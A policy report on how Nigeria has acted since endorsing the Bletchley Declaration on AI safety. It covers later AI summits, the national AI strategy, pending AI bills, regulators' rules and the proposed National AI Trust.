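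In September 2024, Tijani's ministry and the US State Department held a conference in Lagos on global inclusivity and AI. NCAIR describes it as a meeting of Americans and Africans on responsible, ethical and inclusive AI.

### Paris: Nigeria endorses a text that Britain and the United States reject

In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports. Research ICT Africa gives a later total of 61 countries. Nigeria endorsed the statement, although it had been on the same side as Britain at the two earlier summits. This suggests that its interest went beyond staying aligned with the country that had invited it to Bletchley.

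Frontier risk was much less prominent at the Paris summit. In the passages quoted in Arise News' *AI Paris Summit*, governments stressed the need for a "global reflection" on AI and listed safety alongside sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Inclusion had become a leading concern, and the stated priorities included making AI more accessible to reduce digital divides and preventing a few companies from dominating the market.

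Nigeria also took on a more concrete role in Paris, as a founding member of the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Arise News reported eight founding members, but the official statement lists ten, including Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. The platform is meant to support public projects that are now scattered, by helping with data, model development, auditing, computing power, talent and finance. Research ICT Africa puts the investment in Current AI, the public-interest initiative launched at the summit, at $400 million. Arise News did not report what Nigeria had agreed to contribute or what it would receive.

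The governments at the Paris summit looked ahead to an AI summit in Kigali as one of the next milestones. Smart Africa, a pan-African digital alliance, has since created the Africa AI Council to guide AI policy on the continent. According to NCAIR, Nigeria is among the countries represented by the council's 15 founding members.

### New Delhi: a longer list without Nigeria

India held the first summit of the series in the Global South in February 2026, and its declaration attracted by far the most endorsements. The total rose after the event, from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for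 Agricultural Development. Nigeria is on neither that list nor a shorter list of 89 published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, so it doesn't seem to have endorsed the declaration and then withdrawn.

As far as the public record shows, the Nigerian government has not explained this. It may have objected to the text, but a missed deadline or the lack of a senior delegate could have had the same result. The Indian High Commission had promoted the summit in Nigeria as a chance for the two countries to work together, according to Ogbaje's *India–AI Impact Summit 2026 to deepen Nigeria–India collaboration*.

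The declaration contains little that would deter a government worried about taking on obligations. Participants mostly "take note" of initiatives they describe as voluntary, such as a charter on spreading access to AI resources and a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. Research ICT Africa called the commitments "minimal and operationally thin".

The declaration does not use the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". The nearest equivalent is a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which participants note that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise the value of voluntary, industry-led measures. The declaration does not mention that governments had previously agreed there was potential for catastrophic harm.

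Almost every section of the New Delhi text addresses access to AI. Participants describe digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as prerequisites for using AI, and want all countries to be able to develop it as well as adopt it. But the text has no counterpart to the Seoul passage encouraging developing countries to join discussions of governance, only a general call for international cooperation and the involvement of many stakeholders. Over these two years, the published texts gave more weight to demands for access to AI, but not to demands for a role in governing it.

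African attendance shows a similar gap. Nalwoga's *India AI Impact Summit*, written for the African digital policy group CIPESA, found only two African heads of state at the summit, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nalwoga counted 11 African endorsements, one fewer than the ministry's list, and suspected either too little consultation or an agenda that didn't match African priorities. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) adds that discussions of ethics and safety had largely moved to events outside the main programme. One such discussion, the launch of a Global South Network on AI Safety & Evaluations, did take place at the summit venue on the last day.

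Nigerians were active at the New Delhi summit, though their government had little visible presence. The Nigeria AI Collective, a coalition funded by the Luminate foundation, held a meeting for Nigerians working on AI at home and abroad, and exhibited Nigerian tools. Media Career Nigeria's *Nigeria Signals Strategic AI Ambition at Global Summit* (2026) mentions Dubawa AI, which transcribes speech and accounts for local languages and tones, and Nubia AI, which turns complicated datasets into stories and charts. Bayo Adekanmbi of Data Science Nigeria saw the country's presence as a sign of "intention, capability, and ambition". Osasuyi Dirisu, whose Policy Innovation Centre coordinates the collective, wanted Nigerians to collaborate across borders on AI that addresses the country's development problems.

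The article quotes no Nigerian official, and none of the people it quotes discussed frontier risk. They worried mainly about domestic issues. Yetunde Anibaba of Lagos Business School warned that without a coherent approach, Nigeria could become known for "fragmented investments". She wanted government, industry, universities and civil society to treat AI as a shared national priority.

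## What Nigeria has done since on the Declaration's commitments

Nigeria had no national AI strategy when it endorsed the Declaration. Tijani had announced in August 2023 that he would produce one, continuing work his predecessor had begun. In October, the government launched a research scheme with grants of ₦5 million for 45 startups and researchers. Condia judged that Rwanda was ahead. Rwanda's government had adopted an AI policy in April 2023 and earmarked about $76.5 million to carry it out over five years. Kenya, like Nigeria, had no strategy yet.

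Before the Declaration, Nigeria already had an AI and robotics centre, NCAIR, set up within NITDA in November 2020, and a Data Protection Act from June 2023 that gave people rights against fully automated decisions. Both dates come from *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a survey by the policy database Digital Policy Alert and the Nigerian group AI Safety Nigeria.

Nigeria has done much since the Declaration, but very little of it has a documented link to Bletchley. In a foreword to NCAIR's April 2026 review of two years of Nigerian AI policy, Tijani warned readers against crediting the national strategy with everything the review lists. That caution applies even more to the Declaration, which does not appear in the 84-page review.

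### Shared scientific understanding

Nigeria's clearest contribution to a Bletchley commitment is its seat on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the 2 November statement that commissioned this review, tied it directly to the Declaration's commitment to a shared understanding of frontier risks. The reviewers were to summarise existing research without recommending policy. They published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on the panel's procedures.

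Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they wrote the second edition. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content. None of the writers is listed at an African institution.

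More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. If they cannot agree on a point, the report can record the dissenting view. Members are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

The list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, names Olubunmi Ajala, Tijani's technical adviser, as Nigeria's member. It gives no appointment date, so it doesn't show who represented Nigeria on the interim and first editions. It also mistakenly gives South Korea's member Ajala's Nigerian job title. The 2026 edition lists Nigeria among the countries that nominated someone. NCAIR says that Olubayo Adekanmbi of Data Science Nigeria also took part in the advisory process, but the British list has only one person per country, so Adekanmbi's role may have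 been less formal.

It is hard to tell what the seat has achieved. NCAIR presents it as a sign of Nigeria's "growing voice" on AI safety, but doesn't describe any comment that Ajala or Adekanmbi made, or any event in Nigeria to promote the findings.

The second edition is also further from the concerns of Nigerian officials than the first. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. NITDA's director general, Abdullahi, emphasised the danger of bias in a speech on the national strategy reported by TechandBiz. He argued that developers train many global models without African data, which can prejudice the results against local languages and cultures. A separate United Nations scientific panel is meant to cover more of these broader issues. One of its 40 members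 is the Nigerian-Canadian computer scientist Rita Orji, according to Abraham (2026), in *Nigerian-Canadian professor Rita Orji appointed to United Nations independent scientific panel*.

### The national strategy and its one sentence on Bletchley

In April 2024 the ministry held a four-day workshop with about 120 experts, and in August it released a draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*. The draft has one sentence on the Declaration, in a list of Nigeria's international activities, next to one about a US-led coalition to make AI secure by design. The ministry wrote that Nigeria had signed the Declaration with 28 other nations (there were 27, plus the EU), "committing to AI development that mitigates risk". It did not refer to the Declaration again when it set out its objectives and plans.

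The draft's chapters on governance and risk do not use the term "frontier AI" or discuss catastrophic harm. "Existential Risks" and "AI Arms Race" appear only as labels in charts of 25 risk factors, which also include job displacement and being unable to quantify return on investment. The ministry scored the factors for probability and impact but did not explain what it meant by an existential risk or what Nigeria might do about one. It drew much of the discussion from the consultancies PwC, KPMG and McKinsey. A separate table covers threats to the strategy itself, and the only one rated "extreme" is public distrust of AI because of bias and privacy violations.

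Even so, some of the plans match the Declaration's call for risk-based national policies. The ministry proposed an independent AI regulator, an expert group on ethics, a method for assessing projects before deployment, and a national framework for managing "potential safety and security risks". The framework was modelled on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the draft's implementation chapter has only four headings, on governance, milestones, monitoring and funding, with no text under them.

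According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry published the final strategy for 2025 to 2029 on 19 September 2025, almost two years after Bletchley. Buza and Taha report that it cites the Declaration as an international reference point, along with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the American risk framework. The strategy is not binding. The OECD's summary, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), shows that the ministry kept the plans for a regulator and for a framework to cover economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. The ministry has not yet evaluated the strategy but intends to. The strategy's status was still somewhat unclear in March 2026, when Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) described it as ready for rollout but awaiting approval from the National Assembly.

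The list of contributors in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), Nigeria's main AI policy, has 151 entries. Three are staff of NITDA, a key implementing body for the strategy. Meta has five and Huawei seven, which fits Okolo's remark that Meta has helped to shape African AI strategies, although the list doesn't show how much influence anyone had. Okolo and Akerele-Ogunsiji are also on it. The strategy credits Ajala, then NCAIR's national director, with its "modelling". Ajala also advises on the International AI Safety Report, so the report's findings had an obvious route into the strategy, but the August 2024 draft shows little sign of them.

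NITDA's other AI work has more to do with ethics and administration. Its code of practice for AI was still a draft in April 2026. NCAIR describes the draft as guided by fairness, accountability, human dignity and protection from abuse. NITDA's March 2025 AI roadmap is a plan for its own office, with targets such as halving document processing time.

### Bills and rules in 2026

Nigeria had no AI law as of July 2026. Legislators introduced several bills from 2021 onward and consolidated them in December 2024 for a second reading, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. Buza and Taha identify three main proposals before the National Assembly. The House of Representatives has the consolidated bill for a National AI Regulatory Authority (HB 1810) and a broader Nigerian AI Bill from October 2025 (HB 2567). The Senate has a bill from February 2025 to create a National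 AI Commission (SB 731). The full texts are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they mention frontier AI, catastrophic risk or the Declaration.

Existing regulators have moved faster than the legislature. Buza and Taha describe four sets of rules that require some kind of check on AI systems:

| Rules | Body | Date | What they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance guidelines for IT projects | NITDA | Issued February 2025 | Federal institutions need approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more |
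| Standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems | Central Bank of Nigeria | Adopted June 2025; institutions must have the systems from March 2028 | Independent yearly validation of AI models, including for accuracy and bias |
| Data protection directive | Nigeria Data Protection Commission | In effect September 2025 | Organisations test AI tools in low-risk settings, monitor them, and stop using them if they can't reduce the risks enough |
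| Internet Code of Practice | Nigerian Communications Commission | Due to apply from August 2026 | Internet providers notify the regulator before using AI that affects network management or customer engagement |

The start of the internet code became uncertain in July 2026, when the ministry told regulators not to change the rules for online platforms until it had prepared a national framework.

These policies are risk-based in the ordinary sense, and the data protection directive could prevent real harm. But they cover only how Nigerian organisations use AI. A Lagos company that builds a service on a foreign frontier model would have to test it for risks to people's data, but nobody would have to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Buza and Taha don't link any of the four policies to the Declaration.

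### Testing and public-sector capability

Nigeria does not appear to have an AI safety institute or a public plan for one. Buza and Taha's account of the country's AI bodies includes NCAIR, the National AI Trust and the proposed ethics group, but no institute. NCAIR's remit covers research, training and governance, and its two-year review records no safety tests of frontier models. Under the 2024 draft, the planned regulator would "review, and evaluate the use cases and deployment of AI", so it would judge applications more than the underlying models. Lagos State has an online platform where organisations can assess their own AI systems for transparency, accountability and risk.

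The government has done more to build general skills. According to NCAIR, one programme has trained over 2,000 civil servants in data, digital and AI-related work, and Data Science Nigeria, with Microsoft's support, has trained staff of the data protection regulator. The government also backed N-ATLAS, an open-source language model designed to reflect Nigeria's languages. People who can build such a model could also write safety tests in Nigerian languages, though none of this work is itself safety testing.

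Most of the Nigerian work on frontier safety seems to take place outside government. AI Safety Nigeria runs a fellowship, reading groups and workshops on AI governance and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. NCAIR's list of recent papers also includes *Value Imprint*, presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper introduces a way to audit the human values embedded in the datasets of human preferences that developers use to train models. The Declaration's signatories wanted to encourage this sort of research, though NCAIR doesn't link the paper to the Declaration.

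### The National AI Trust

Tijani's most ambitious proposal for AI governance is the National AI Trust. Nigeria's cabinet, the Federal Executive Council, approved it on 4 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* describes a planned body of ten AI experts and two ministers who would raise resources, provide oversight, guide AI development and direct investment to important sectors. Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede, chairman of the financial group Access Holdings, accepted a place on it, according to Blueprint's *FG appoints Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede into National AI Trust*.

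The ministry was still working out the Trust's design more than a year later. In June 2026, Tijani presented his vision for it at a two-day meeting in London, according to the ministry's *Dr. 'Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria's AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*. He described a mostly economic purpose. He said AI was becoming "the operating system for how countries compete" and the Trust would ensure that Nigeria was part of the change. He also wanted "participation beyond the US and the West" as AI systems spread, so the Trust is partly an attempt to gain a say in how AI develops.

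Safety is a smaller part of the published plans. TechandBiz describes a body of independent trustees who would ensure that people develop and deploy AI tools safely and for the benefit of all citizens. But in the ministry's report of the London meeting, Tijani does not mention the Declaration or frontier models, and the ministry describes no power to test, license or withdraw an AI system. As far as the public record shows, the Trust would advise, coordinate and raise money.

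The Trust's independence is also unsettled. Warwick Business School, which hosted the meeting, says the Trust will be separate from the government. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 plan to give two ministers seats, unless the ministry has dropped that plan. Tijani hopes the Trust will outlast the present government, which would probably require a firm legal basis and money that a later minister couldn't simply withdraw.

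These questions were still open at two further meetings, in Lagos on 29 July and in Abuja on 4 August. *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust*, by CcHUB, the Lagos innovation organisation leading the design work, lists the topics as the Trust's theory of change, legal longevity, financial independence and the legitimacy of its selection process. CcHUB described the Trust as "being established" under a presidential directive. NCAIR had already listed it as established in April, although the cabinet had only approved it.

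### Did endorsement outrun implementation?

Nigerian critics mostly complain about the national strategy and rarely mention the Declaration. BusinessDay journalist Balogun cites a report on African AI policy that praised Nigeria's multilingual models and scaling hubs but found too little committed financing. Media Career Nigeria reported that the Nigerians who called for more coordination at the New Delhi summit were also talking about the strategy.

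Almost three years after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, Nigeria had plans for a regulator and a risk framework but had not put either in place, and the Trust had no settled mandate. Nigerian officials had said almost nothing in public about the catastrophic risks they had acknowledged in 2023.

The Declaration lets each country act according to its circumstances and puts particular responsibility on the developers of frontier models, none of whom are Nigerian. This is a good defence of Nigeria's record on testing. Nigeria has no access to foreign models before their release, and its government is short of skilled staff and computing power, so it has reason to spend on other things first. It could still test open models, but other countries' institutes can do much of that work.

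A lack of computing power is a weaker explanation for the gaps in national policy. The Declaration's agenda of risk-based policies applied to every endorsing country, and a risk framework needs a few capable officials more than computing power. The ministry had already found an American framework to adapt. The strategy could also have explained, with little extra work, what a dangerous frontier model could mean for Nigeria's hospitals, banks or elections. At Seoul, Nigeria also recognised a role in managing the risks of models that people in the country use but do not develop. Many Nigerians may already be using them. NCAIR cites a survey by Google and Ipsos in which 88% of Nigerian adults reported using AI chatbots, although Bengio and colleagues think adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa.

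Other African governments have not done much better. Buza and Taha compared Nigeria with eight other African countries and found that none of the nine had a comprehensive AI law. South Africa had to withdraw its national AI policy after people discovered that some of its sources didn't exist. The comparison with Kenya is less favourable to Nigeria. Kenya also had no AI strategy in 2023, but it has since joined the international network of AI safety institutes, and in February 2026 its Senate received a bill that would require risk assessments, human oversight and safeguards for the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems. The bill isn't law yet, but its contents are known, unlike those of Nigeria's bills.
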